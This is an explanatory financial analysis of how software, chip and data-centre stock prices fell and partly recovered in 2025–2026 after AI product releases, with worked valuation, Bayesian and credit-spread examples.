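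An event study can help judge a single day's fall such as IBM's. It calculates an abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (α + βRₘ)

R is the share's return that day and Rₘ is the market's. The researcher estimates α and β from how the share moved with the market in an earlier, quieter period. Suppose IBM's α is about zero, its β is 0.7, and the market fell 1%. IBM should have fallen 0.7%, so the other 12.3 points of its 13% fall are abnormal. If IBM's abnormal returns usually have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, this one is about eight times as large, too large to be ordinary noise. The calculation doesn't show whether investors reacted to the COBOL post or the Citrini essay.

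*AI Agents in Financial Markets* applies the method to several announcements of new agent abilities to see which kinds of companies investors revalued. Using several dates helps because unrelated news should average out. The paper presents the exercise as exploratory, and its evidence is better suited to showing that such revaluations happen than to estimating their usual size.

### Whether required returns rose

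The alternative explanation is that investors wanted a higher return from software shares. Researchers can at least check how AI news affects one part of that return, the yield on safe government bonds.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tracks US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for about six weeks. At some maturities, the average fall was more than a tenth of a percentage point. The falls began before the releases, perhaps because outside experts had tested some of the models early. To check that the results weren't due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi compared them with results for randomly chosen dates in the same years. They also used Metaculus, a forecasting website, to separate releases that made its users expect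 general AI sooner from releases that made them expect it later. Yields fell significantly only around releases that made users expect it sooner.

Lower yields should have helped software shares. If the discount rate of Steady, the hypothetical company used earlier, fell by 0.1 percentage points and nothing else changed, its value would rise by 1.7%. But yields might fall because investors expect the economy to grow more slowly. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. If Steady's growth rate also fell by that amount, its value would still rise by 0.9%.

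They mention other possible reasons for the lower yields. AI may shift income towards wealthy households that save a lot, or improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Neither should hurt software companies in particular. All 30 releases came before the software fall, so the results don't cover yields in February 2026. But they make it hard to argue that AI news typically lowers share prices by raising the safe interest rate.

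The S&P 500 set a record in the first week of February, and Kitco's *US software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets* (2026) found that energy, materials, consumer staples and industrial shares had each gained at least 10% while software was falling. A general rise in required returns would have lowered those prices too, so it probably does not explain the fall in software shares.

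The possibility that investors required a higher return for the risk of software alone is much harder to dismiss. Steady would lose 26% of its value if its discount rate rose by 2.1 points, and a company with a three-point gap between its discount rate and its growth rate would lose as much from a rise of just over one point. Investors who had considered software a safe business with loyal customers could easily have raised the return they required by that much. Displacement risk could have raised the required return and lowered expected cash flows at the same time, and the studies of share returns can't separate the two effects.

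### Objections at the time

Many analysts thought the trigger was too small to justify the fall. Anthropic had described the plug-ins as a relatively minor update, and they were available only in a test version for Apple computers. Mark Murphy, who led software research at J.P. Morgan, called it an "illogical leap" to expect every company to replace its most important software because of such tools. Gartner, a technology research firm, thought Cowork might disrupt individual tasks but would not replace the applications that run critical operations. An Anthropic executive told The Wall Street Journal that linking the market's moves to a single product was an overreach.

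These analysts were probably right about the plug-ins, but investors could still learn from the legal plug-in that an AI developer was willing to sell directly to the customers of specialist software companies. Suppose investors had put the chance of serious competition from AI developers at 10%, and thought it would reduce a software company's value by 60%. If they raised that chance to 30%, even without expecting plug-ins to replace anyone's payroll system, the company's value would fall by 13%, about as much as the index lost in the five sessions to 3 February.

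Others pointed to problems that AI had not caused. Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global, noted that software companies' growth had dropped from about 30% in 2021 and 2022 and never recovered. Share-based pay had more than doubled since 2019. Salesforce had spent heavily on buybacks, but its share count had hardly fallen because it kept issuing new shares to employees. Part of the apparent reaction to AI may therefore have been an overdue reassessment of mature companies. AI also contributed to some of the slowdown, because customers were spending money on it that might once have gone to new software.

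Dubach reported in March that large American software companies still traded at 32.4 times forecast earnings. For a company that pays out all its earnings, that multiple implies a gap of only about 3.1 percentage points between its discount rate and its growth rate. Losing another percentage point of growth would lower its value by a further quarter. Real companies reinvest part of their earnings, which would make the gap even narrower. Dubach nevertheless thought the shares were cheap, partly because chip companies traded at 43.6 times earnings, but that comparison is weak support because chip shares were expensive too.

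Some of the selling may have had little to do with anyone's view of AI. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson said in Fortune's *Trillion dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path* (2026) that the fall "self-perpetuates", because lower prices lead other investors to sell. Hedge funds had made $24 billion by betting against software, according to Dubach, and index funds had to sell shares in good and bad companies alike when their own investors withdrew money.

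The bank Chase (2026) reported that software's relative strength index had dropped to 18, the lowest since 1990. This index compares the average size of recent gains with that of recent losses:

RSI = 100 − 100/(1 + average gain/average loss)

A reading of 18 means that average losses were about 4.6 times average gains. Traders often treat anything below 30 as a sign that selling has gone too far, and Dubach thought the low reading marked a likely turning point. But the formula uses only past prices, so it would give the same reading for a panic and a well-founded fall if the price movements were the same. Buyers who relied on it in early February saw prices fall further in April.

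A more specific criticism was that investors had failed to distinguish between kinds of software. Dubach borrows a distinction between systems of record and systems of engagement from the investment manager Janus Henderson. Systems of record, such as accounting programs, hold a company's official data and are risky to replace. Systems of engagement are tools people work with, such as programs for writing marketing material, and an agent could do much of what they are used for. On 9 April, however, Workday, whose software holds companies' personnel records, and Adobe, which sells design tools, were both among companies whose shares fell between 3.7% and 6.8%. Similar falls aren't necessarily a mistake, because a system of record can keep every customer and still lose seats. But if switching costs have any value, a company like Workday should lose a much smaller share of its customers each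 year.

### Whether investors' two fears conflict

While software shares were falling, investors also worried that the large cloud companies would never earn back what they were spending on AI. Edwards (2026) describes in *Tech stocks go into free fall* how, until shortly before the fall, investors had mostly treated about $600 billion a year of this spending as good news for the companies that received it. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, thought the two fears contradicted each other. He reasoned that if AI is good enough to replace business software, the companies that supply it should earn excellent returns, and that software companies have nothing to fear if those returns are poor because customers find little use for AI.

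Software and cloud shares can consistently fall together if investors are unsure whether AI will succeed. Suppose investors had valued a software company and a cloud company at 100 each. They now see an even chance that AI succeeds, which would make the software company worth 60 and the cloud company 110. If AI disappoints, the software company would be worth 100 and the cloud company 70. The software company's shares should fall to 80 and the cloud company's to 90, even though neither outcome would lower the value of both companies.

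Both fears could come true at once. Dubach puts the 2026 investment plans of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at nearly $700 billion. If the equipment lasts five years and investors require a 10% annual return, it has to earn about $185 billion a year after running costs. Gartner forecast total software spending of $1.43 trillion in 2026. Suppose AI tools replaced a tenth of that, or $143 billion, and customers paid half as much for the AI as they had paid for the software. AI suppliers would take in about $72 billion a year before running costs, less than half of what they need. Software companies would lose a tenth of their revenue, and a loss of that size lowered the example company's value by 27%.

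Arya's argument is stronger when the danger to software companies is losing seats. A customer that no longer needs an employee might save $2,000 a year on software and $100,000 on pay. An AI supplier that charged 5% of the saved pay would earn $5,000, more than twice what the software company lost. If agents replaced enough office workers to ruin the per-seat business, AI suppliers could have a much larger market than software companies ever had. Their investments would then fail only if competition pushed the price of AI close to the cost of running it, much as competition among cables pushed down the price of carrying data when Global Crossing went bankrupt.

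## The recovery of software stocks after April 2026

Software shares reached their lowest point of 2026 in mid-April, days after Anthropic announced Mythos. By early October they had regained everything they had lost since January. Large software companies had reported strong results in between, but only for two quarters, and the fall had mostly reflected doubts about cash flows in the 2030s. A rebound of that size makes sense only if investors can infer something about those later years from strong results in 2026.

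### From the April low to December

| Date | Measure | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | IGV software fund | About 37% below its September 2025 record |
| 18 May | S&P 500 software and services index | 13.7% down for the year |
| 31 August | IGV software fund | About 7% below its record |
| 6 October | S&P 500 software and services index | Highest since November 2025 |
| Late November | Software shares in the S&P 500 | Slightly down for the year |

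Figures in White (2026), *Software Stocks Show Resilience After Volatility in 2026*, imply that the fund gained 48% in four and a half months. The index rose about 17% between 9 April and 18 May, the date of the figure in Nishant (2026), *US software stocks attempt a rebound as investors reassess AI risks*. July to September was its best quarter since the second quarter of 2020, according to Sunil (2026), *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*.

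Some of the money came from investors selling chip stocks. *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an index of chip stocks fell 12% in two trading days in early July as investors moved into software. The same shift happened on a larger scale in November. *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (Herbert, 2026), a *Financial Times* article published in Arabic, cites data from the bank State Street showing that institutions had cut their chip holdings sharply and bought software. Earlier in the year, hedge funds' favourite bet had been to hold more chip shares and fewer software shares than the index. Reversing that bet would raise software prices even without new information about software companies.

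Software held up better than chips in November but did not keep all its gains. The index was up for the year on 6 October, but by late November software shares were slightly down.

### What Salesforce, ServiceNow and Workday reported

Salesforce sells software for managing sales and customer service. Its contracted revenue is the amount customers have agreed to pay for services it has not yet provided. The table's figures for the first two quarters come from the company's releases, Salesforce (2026) and Salesforce (2026), and the third-quarter figures come from Eastmoney's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026).

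| Quarter ending | Revenue | Contracted revenue due within a year | Contracted revenue due later |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $11.1 billion | $33.6 billion | $34.3 billion |
| July 2026 | $11.3 billion | $33.5 billion | $32.8 billion |
| October 2026 | $11.6 billion | $33.6 billion | $31.7 billion |

Salesforce's revenue in the October quarter was 13% higher than a year earlier. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) reports that $470 million of it came from Informatica, a data-management company that Salesforce had bought. Without Informatica, revenue grew a little over 8%. Earnings per share rose 13% although net income fell 2.5%, because Salesforce had bought back $25 billion of its own shares. Free cash flow fell 33% from a year earlier, but it varies a lot between quarters, and in August the company expected it to grow 4% to 5% for the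 full year.

Marc Benioff, the chief executive, said in August that attrition, the rate at which customers leave, was "near its lowest level ever". In December he told analysts that Salesforce had lengthened its contracts of every type (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). The contract figures don't yet show much sign of the longer contracts. Revenue due more than a year ahead shrank by 8% in six months. Part of that decline is seasonal, because Salesforce signs many of its largest contracts around the end of its financial year in January. But compared with October 2025, revenue due later grew only about 6%, while revenue due within a year grew 14%. Longer contracts should have made the later revenue grow faster than the revenue due within a year, unless they are too recent to show in the figures.

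Salesforce's AI revenue grew much faster, from a small base. Annual recurring revenue from Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, passed $1.5 billion in the July quarter, up more than 240%. Some of that growth came from counting other AI products in the figure for the first time. Even with those products included, the figure is about 3% of Salesforce's annual revenue.

On 2 December Salesforce forecast that contracted revenue due within a year would grow 9% in the following quarter, when analysts had expected 11%. Its shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading. Much of the slowdown from 14% to 9% came from a change in the comparison. Salesforce completed its purchase of Informatica in November 2025, so from now on the year-earlier figures include Informatica too.

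ServiceNow's third-quarter results had produced a larger fall, with its shares losing more than 24% the next day, 29 October. Revenue grew 20.5%, and the company raised its 2026 target for new yearly AI contracts to $1.7 billion. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026), acquisition costs cut its operating margin from 17% to 9.5%. TMTPost's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌* attributes investors' alarm to the forecast that growth in contracted revenue due within a year would slow to 18.5%, from a currency-adjusted 21%.

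Fast, the hypothetical company whose cash flow grows 20% a year for a decade, would lose 15% of its value if it grew two and a half percentage points more slowly in each of those years. ServiceNow's shares lost considerably more, so investors probably expected its growth to slow by more than that.

By 16 November ServiceNow's shares were at $99.37, according to EconoTimes' *ServiceNow Stock Falls $2.88 to Close at $99.37 on NYSE* (2026). That price valued the shares at about $103 billion in total, close to the $105 billion enterprise value from which Breakingviews had calculated implied growth of 0.9% in February. If enterprise value was again $105 billion, moving the calculation forward a year with the same forecasts gives implied growth of 0.5%. Investors were therefore roughly as pessimistic about ServiceNow's distant future as during the sell-off, after most of a year in which revenue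 grew by a fifth.

Workday also beat earnings estimates in August, and its shares rose nearly 28% that month. They fell more than 6% on the day of ServiceNow's collapse. The Information's *Why the SaaSpocalypse Isn’t Over For Workday* judged that AI was unlikely to replace Workday completely but might limit its growth. ("SaaSpocalypse" was the popular name for the sell-off.)

### Security companies and the rest

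Software shares had fallen together in the spring. TMTPost's *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026) reports that an equal-weighted index of 153 business-software companies was down 23.8% by 10 April. The S&P 500 software index, in which Microsoft and a few other giants make up most of the weight, fell by a similar amount. The recovery was much less even, as the changes from the start of 2026 to late November show.

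| Company | Main business | Share price in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Security | +89% |
| CrowdStrike | Security | +72% |
| Salesforce | Sales and customer service | Down more than 30% |
| Adobe | Design | Down more than 30% |
| Intuit | Tax and accounting | −58% |

An investor who put the same amount into each of these five companies in January would have gained as much as 9%, although three of the five had lost 30% or more. Intuit's shares would have to rise 138% to return to their starting price.

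Investors sold shares in security companies in April because they feared Mythos would compete with them. They later decided that AI would make attacks more common and that customers would have to pay for more protection. Customers need that protection even if they employ fewer people, so security companies are less exposed to the loss of seats that threatens other software companies. Their share prices still reflected a lot of optimism. CrowdStrike's shares had more than doubled for the year by early October, but by late November they had fallen at least 14% from that level.

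Salesforce shares lost all of their recovery gains. They were down roughly 20% for the year in late August, then rose 22% in a week after strong results, which took them close to their January price. By late November they were down more than 30%, before the company's disappointing forecast in December. Adobe shares rose 53% between late June and the end of August, then lost much of that gain.

Analysts also struggled to predict which companies AI would hurt. In May, Bank of America's researchers recommended ServiceNow as "too entrenched" in large companies to challenge easily, and told clients to avoid Salesforce because they considered its business model permanently impaired. On one day five months later, ServiceNow's shares performed worse than Salesforce's. Cailianshe's *美股AI风向变了* (2026) quotes Lawrence Jamieson of Barclays as saying that investors now divided the sector into long-term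 winners and others, but that software companies were still selling very few new shares. Companies and their owners usually wait for a price they like before selling shares, so the low number of sales suggests that confidence had not fully returned.

### How little one good year adds

Between the end of March and early October, analysts raised their forecast of the software sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% to 20.6%. Expected earnings for the year therefore rose by about 6% (1.206/1.138 = 1.06).

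If Steady, the hypothetical company with a 9% discount rate and 3% growth, earns 6% more cash next year and then returns to its old path, its value rises by a third of one per cent. If the extra 6% lasts forever, its value rises by 6%. The software index gained at least 35% between its April low and 6 October, so even a permanent 6% increase in cash would leave a gain of about 27% unexplained. For Steady, a gain of that size would require long-run growth 1.3 points higher, a discount rate 1.3 points lower, or smaller changes in both.

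Most of the rebound must therefore have come from higher expectations for later years or a lower required return, just as most of the fall had come from the opposite changes. Good results in 2026 could cause these changes only by giving investors evidence about the future, and investors have often overreacted to such evidence, as Bordalo and colleagues found with growth forecasts.

### Renewals as evidence about 2035

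Contracts are a software company's firmest evidence of future revenue, but they cover only a short period. SmartArena's *ServiceNow v treťom štvrťroku 2026 zvýšil celkové tržby o 20,5 %* (2026) puts ServiceNow's total contracted revenue at $29.7 billion, about 1.8 years of revenue at the current rate. Salesforce has $65.3 billion, or about 1.4 years. For a company like Steady, cash flows from the next two years make up 11% of its value, and those from 2035 onward make up 64%.

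Renewal rates are better evidence, since customers who expect to replace a product soon are less likely to renew, but long contracts delay the signal. If every customer had a three-year contract and equal numbers expired each month, only about a quarter of the customers under contract when Anthropic released the Cowork plug-ins would have had a chance to leave by the end of October 2026. If Salesforce does lengthen its contracts, its revenue will be safer, but any problem will take even longer to appear in its attrition rate.

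A numerical example shows how much investors should change their minds after a software company has a good year. In April they consider three possible futures for the company, all with the same cash flow next year and a 9% discount rate. The probabilities are invented, and the values are calculated from the growth rates.

| Future cash flow | Value | Probability in April | Chance of strong results in 2026 | Probability after strong results |
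|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption: grows 3% a year for ever | 100 | 50% | 90% | 62% |
| Slow disruption: grows 3% for five years, then shrinks 3% a year | 60 | 30% | 80% | 33% |
| Fast disruption: shrinks 11% a year from next year | 30 | 20% | 20% | 5% |

The company is worth 74 in April, about where the software index stood on a scale that sets its January level at 100. The overall chance of strong results is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.73. Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of each future is its old probability times the chance of strong results in that future, divided by 0.73. For slow disruption, this is 0.3 × 0.8/0.73, or 33%.

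Strong results raise the company's value by 12%, to 83. Fast disruption is now much less likely, but slow disruption is slightly more likely, because strong results in 2026 are almost as common when disruption comes late as when it never comes. Even if the results ruled out fast disruption completely, without changing the relative odds of the other outcomes, the value would rise only to 85.

The real index returned to 100. Investors may have been far too pessimistic in April, in which case much of the rebound corrected that mistake. They may have treated evidence against fast disruption as evidence against any disruption. Or they may have begun to accept a lower return from software shares.

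The example depends heavily on how early slow disruption would become visible. If customers planning to use agents were already cutting seats, strong results would be less likely in the slow case. Lowering the probability of strong results in that case from 80% to 50% raises the value after strong results from 83 to 86. Figures on seats and prices are therefore more useful than attrition for judging the distant future. Benioff called Salesforce's seats "durable" in December, but a count of seats over time would be better evidence.

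### How long displacement takes to reach profits

Kakhbod and colleagues provide some historical evidence on timing. They used language models to summarise companies' annual reports and other firms' patents, going back five years, then converted the summaries into lists of numbers that are closer together when the texts are more alike. They measured a company's exposure as the similarity between its own technologies and other companies' patents, giving more weight to more valuable patents.

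Between 1997 and 2019, a company whose exposure was one standard deviation higher had profit growth about 11% lower after one year and 29% lower after five, so most of the damage came after the first year. Some of the damage came from rivals' better products. In the researchers' model, the rest comes from higher costs, because companies that adopt a new technology bid up the pay of the specialists that all the companies need.

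Taken at face value, these figures are mildly good news for software companies. If agents had begun displacing them in early 2026 at the historical pace, part of the damage should have appeared within a year, but analysts raised their earnings forecasts instead. However, the measure starts some time after invention. Patents take time to obtain, and those in the sample could be up to five years old, so many of the inventions had existed for years before the first 11% appeared. By contrast, Cowork was less than a year old in December 2026.

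The measure also excludes inventions by private companies and unpatented inventions, including those kept secret. Anthropic and OpenAI were private when software shares fell, so a comparable measure for 2026 would miss some of the most important competitors. The results are also averages over many technologies, most of them much less general than AI.

Kakhbod and colleagues' findings for whole industries fit the rebound better. Industries with more creative destruction did not have detectably different average productivity, but the gap between their fastest- and slowest-growing companies was wider. Displacement can therefore be well under way in an industry whose average looks healthy, so the recovery of the software index is weak evidence that Adobe or Intuit is safe.

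### Was the fall a mistake, or early?

*The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, by Henriques, Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian (2026), calls the sell-off a misguided panic. It argues that investors had the threat backwards, because AI models are becoming interchangeable while the customer records inside Salesforce are hard to replace. On this view, cheaper AI would make those records more valuable, since an AI agent trying to close a sale needs records of who the customer is, what they bought before and what terms they were offered.

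The argument is persuasive that customers will keep Salesforce, but less persuasive about what they will pay. In December Salesforce introduced a plug-in that lets people update sales records by talking to ChatGPT, after similar links with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The data stays in Salesforce, under its permissions and controls. But if salespeople rarely open Salesforce itself, their employers may question paying for a seat for each of them. Salesforce could instead charge for agents' use of the data, and its value would then depend on whether that income replaced the revenue from seats.

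Those who think disruption is only slower than feared accept most of the same evidence. Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, said in October that disruption "didn't happen anywhere near as fast" as some on Wall Street had expected. *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It's Not Wrong* (Selland, 2026) argues that investors were early and worried about the wrong products first. One person can replace a personal writing or planning tool in an afternoon, and AI developers are now competing for that market. Systems such as Workday and Salesforce are safer for the moment, but may lose tasks to agents one by one.

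This second view fits the evidence from 2026 somewhat better, because it explains why renewals can hold up while investors still put a low price on ServiceNow's later years. It is also harder to refute, since after any good year its supporters can say the trouble will come later. A specific date would make it easier to test, and Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management suggested the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat to traditional software firms.

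In the numerical example, suppose the chance of strong results in late 2027 is 90% without disruption, 50% with slow disruption and 5% with fast disruption. The company's value rises from 83 to 91 if results are strong and falls to 63, a loss of 24%, if they are not. If contracts last three years, about a third of the customers under contract when the plug-ins appeared would still not have had a chance to leave by late 2027.

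## Chip and data-centre stocks: January 2025 and autumn 2026

Some of the money that investors put into software in November 2026 came from selling chip shares. Companies that make AI chips or run data centres were expected to benefit most from AI, and many had grown very quickly. Their shares still fell, because a buyer pays mainly for cash that will arrive years later, much of it from data centres that have yet to be built.

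A hypothetical chip company will have free cash flow of 100 next year, growing 15% a year through year ten and 3% a year afterwards. If investors require a 10% annual return, the company is worth 3,115. The next two years account for 6% of that value, and the years after the tenth account for 64%. If investors cut their growth forecast for the first ten years from 15% to 12%, the company loses 18% of its value, although next year's cash flow is the same.

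### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

Nvidia designs the chips that most AI developers use. On 27 January 2025 its shares fell 17%, from $142.62 to $118.42. It lost $589 billion of market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Investors were reacting to R1, a free model that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had released a week earlier. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many tests of mathematics and programming. The final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost $5.6 million, while OpenAI had spent more than $100 million on GPT-4.

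The $5.6 million did not include earlier experiments, staff or the purchase of chips. DeepSeek had published the figure a month before Nvidia's fall, so investors learned little that day. But DeepSeek was now getting more attention, because its app had just reached the top of Apple's American download chart.

Sellers argued that developers would buy fewer chips if they could train and run good models with much less computing. Broadcom, another chip designer, fell 17%, and Vistra, an electricity company that investors expected to supply data centres, fell 28%. Apple and Salesforce, which stood to gain from cheap AI, rose 3% and 4%, so a general rise in the discount rate probably did not cause these falls.

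Microsoft's Satya Nadella replied that cheaper AI would lead people to use much more of it. He cited the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Whether the same happens with chips depends on how strongly users respond to price. Let c be the computing that one task needs, and suppose the price of a task is proportional to c. If a 1% fall in price leads users to request ε% more tasks, the number of tasks is proportional to c^(−ε). Total computing is the number of tasks times the computing each one needs, so it is proportional to

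c × c^(−ε) = c^(1−ε)

The table shows what happens when developers find a way to do each task with 90% less computing.

| Response to price (ε) | Number of tasks | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | Falls 68% |
| 1.0 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | More than triples |

Buyers and sellers of Nvidia's shares were therefore disagreeing about whether ε was above one, and nobody had good evidence on it in January 2025. The formula also leaves out the risk that, if efficient models run well on cheaper chips, Nvidia's customers may buy from other makers even while total demand grows. Nvidia was keeping about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, so it had a lot to lose from a price war.

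Demand for chips rose. Nvidia's revenue grew from $130 billion in the financial year that ended the day before the fall to about $216 billion in the next one. This doesn't prove that ε was above one, because models also became more capable over the same period, which would have raised demand even at unchanged prices. R1 and similar models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so each question takes more computing than before.

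By June 2025 Nvidia's shares had regained the whole loss. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company reached a record value of about $5.7 trillion in the early autumn of 2026, roughly twice its value at the end of the DeepSeek fall. Two months later its shares were at $152.55, only 7% above their price just before the DeepSeek fall 22 months earlier. Nvidia's revenue had grown by far more over the same period.

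### The fall in chip shares in autumn 2026

The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, doubled in the first half of 2026 and then lost more than a third of its value. The table's levels up to November come from *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026), and those for December come from *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026).

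| Date | Chip index |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7,083 |
| 22 June 2026 (record) | 14,635 |
| End of September | 12,629 |
| 30 October | 10,689 |
| 30 November | 9,439 |
| 3 December | 10,002 |
| 4 December | 9,362 |

The index lost 25% over October and November, falling more than 10% in each month. It had not had two such falls in a row since 2008. It was still up 33% for the year at the end of November. Nvidia and Marvell, which makes networking chips for data centres, each fell by about a quarter in November, but Broadcom lost less than 1%. Broadcom helps Google and other companies design their own AI chips, so some investors may have expected Nvidia to lose customers to those chips.

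The trouble started with borrowing. American interest rates had risen late in the summer, and Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) describes growing doubts about "neoclouds", smaller companies that borrow to build data centres and rent out computing power. CoreWeave, one of the best known, had taken on more than $51 billion of debt and other obligations, according to *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026). In mid-October its bonds fell to distressed prices, as Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) reports, and its shares lost 25% in a week.

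In the American elections of 3 November, the Democrats won back both houses of Congress, and voters elected candidates and passed ballot measures that aimed to limit the building of data centres. Share prices rose the next day but collapsed on 5 November. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that, between the rise and the collapse, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, acknowledged that building in the United States was "going to be harder" and said that every large cloud company was considering sites abroad.

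| | Change on 5 November |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −4.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −5.5% |
| Chip index | −12.3% |
| Nvidia | −9.3% |
| AMD, a rival chip designer | −17.3% |
| CoreWeave | −9.8% |
| GE Vernova, which makes power equipment | −7.5% |
| Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet | −2% to −4% |

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the data-centre capacity due to open in America in 2028 at risk. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology shares, expected at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 planned AI data centres never to open, and up to 20% to face a much longer wait for approval. He still thought the big technology companies would spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, but now expected the growth of that spending to peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029.

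The chip index fell by 11% on 20 November and by 8% on 24 November. It fell another 6.4% on 4 December, after a report that OpenAI's sales had stopped growing. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target. Nvidia also said it would file its quarterly accounts late.

### Late cash, lost cash and dearer borrowing

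At a 10% discount rate, delaying a payment by two years divides its present value by 1.1², or 1.21. A payment with a present value of $1 would then be worth 83 cents, a loss of 17%.

A data-centre owner can lose a much larger share of its profit than that. Suppose a centre costs 100 and will earn cash worth 120 on the day it opens, a profit of 20. If the owner postpones both the spending and the income by two years, the profit is still worth 16.5 today. But if the owner has already spent the 100 and has to wait two years for permission to open, the income is worth only 99 today and the whole profit is gone.

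Delay is also worse for equipment that quickly goes out of date. A chip that would earn 30 a year for five years is worth 114 at a 10% discount rate. If it sits unused for the first two years and a better chip still replaces it on the original date, it earns income for only three years and is worth 62. The delay removes almost half its value because two years of income are never earned.

The next table applies delays, losses and higher required returns to the example chip company, whose value is 3,115. It assumes that all the company's customers are American data centres, which exaggerates the effect on real chip makers. Next year is 2027.

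| Change | Value | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the cash flow of 2028 arrives two years late | 3,110 | 0.2% |
| 30% of the cash flow of 2028 never arrives | 3,087 | 0.9% |
| Growth stops for two years and then resumes | 2,748 | 12% |
| 10% of all cash flow from 2028 onward never arrives | 2,813 | 10% |
| 30% of all cash flow from 2028 onward never arrives | 2,208 | 29% |
| Investors require 11% instead of 10% | 2,657 | 15% |

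UBS's estimate covers only the capacity due in 2028. Even if chip makers lost 30% of that year's cash flow and never recovered it, their value should fall by less than 1%, yet the chip index fell 12% on the day. Investors must also have worried about many later years, or started to require a higher return. A two-year pause in growth and a permanent loss of a tenth of cash flow, as in Ives's low estimate of cancelled sites, would lower the example company's value by 20%, which is not far from the index's 25% loss over two months.

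A rise in safe interest rates did not cause the fall on 5 November, because the ten-year government bond yield dropped that day from 4.90% to 4.84%. Investors may have required more compensation for risk, since the VIX, which measures how much volatility they expect in the S&P 500, rose by more than 65%. The smaller losses at Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet are consistent with a fear that data-centre building would be delayed. These companies already own many data centres, which become more valuable if rivals can't build new ones, and they also earn money from other businesses.

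CoreWeave has less room to wait, because lenders want their money on fixed dates whether or not a data centre has opened. Investors follow such risks through credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly premium, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. If h is the yearly chance of default and L is the fraction of the debt that lenders would lose, a fair spread is roughly

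spread = h × L

Prior (2026), in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk*, put CoreWeave's spread at a record 1,314 basis points, or 13.14% a year, on 25 November. Traders usually assume that lenders would lose 60% in a default, which makes h about 22% a year and the chance of default within five years about 70%. If lenders would lose 80%, that chance falls to about 60%. Both figures probably exaggerate what investors believed, because sellers of default insurance also charge for bearing the risk. But an analyst quoted by Owen regards anything above 1,000 basis points as a general sign of distress. DiMauro (2026), in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*, reports that buyers had also been seeking protection against default by Oracle, a much larger company.

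CoreWeave's management replied that its customers had already agreed to buy $104 billion of services, enough to cover its debt commitments. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026) points out that part of this sum depends on CoreWeave having the capacity and delivering the services. CoreWeave must also pay for power, staff and equipment out of that revenue. If its data centres open late, it will still have to pay interest on schedule while the revenue is delayed.

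Expensive borrowing can cause a delayed project to be cancelled. Suppose a data centre costs 100, of which the owner borrows 80, and earns 12 a year after running costs and wear. At an interest rate of 8%, lenders receive 6.4 and the owner keeps 5.6. At 12%, the owner keeps only 2.4. At around 17%, the rate implied by a spread of 13 percentage points over safe bonds, the owner would lose 1.6 a year. Nobody would start such a project, and the chip makers would lose the order. Higher interest rates for a few weak borrowers can therefore reduce Nvidia's cash flow even if Nvidia has no trouble raising money itself.

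The news about OpenAI on 4 December raised a different concern, that customers might not pay enough for AI to justify the data centres. If equipment lasts five years and investors require 10%, $1 trillion of spending in a year has to earn about $264 billion a year after running costs. OpenAI's revenue was less than a fifth of that. OpenAI did not have to pay for everything, because other AI developers also rent computing and cloud companies use a lot of it themselves. Still, two flat months at the best-known AI company were evidence of weak demand, which easier building permits would not fix.

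### Goldman Sachs's estimate of AI's added profits

A fall of a third from a record doesn't show that the record price was wrong. In November 2025, before most of the rise, Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang of Goldman Sachs compared the increase in AI companies' market value with the profits AI might plausibly add to the economy (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom*). They estimated the present value of the added income for owners of capital in the United States at $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. Since ChatGPT's release, companies involved in AI or close to it had gained more than $19 trillion in value. Chip companies and private AI developers alone had gained more than the $8 trillion baseline.

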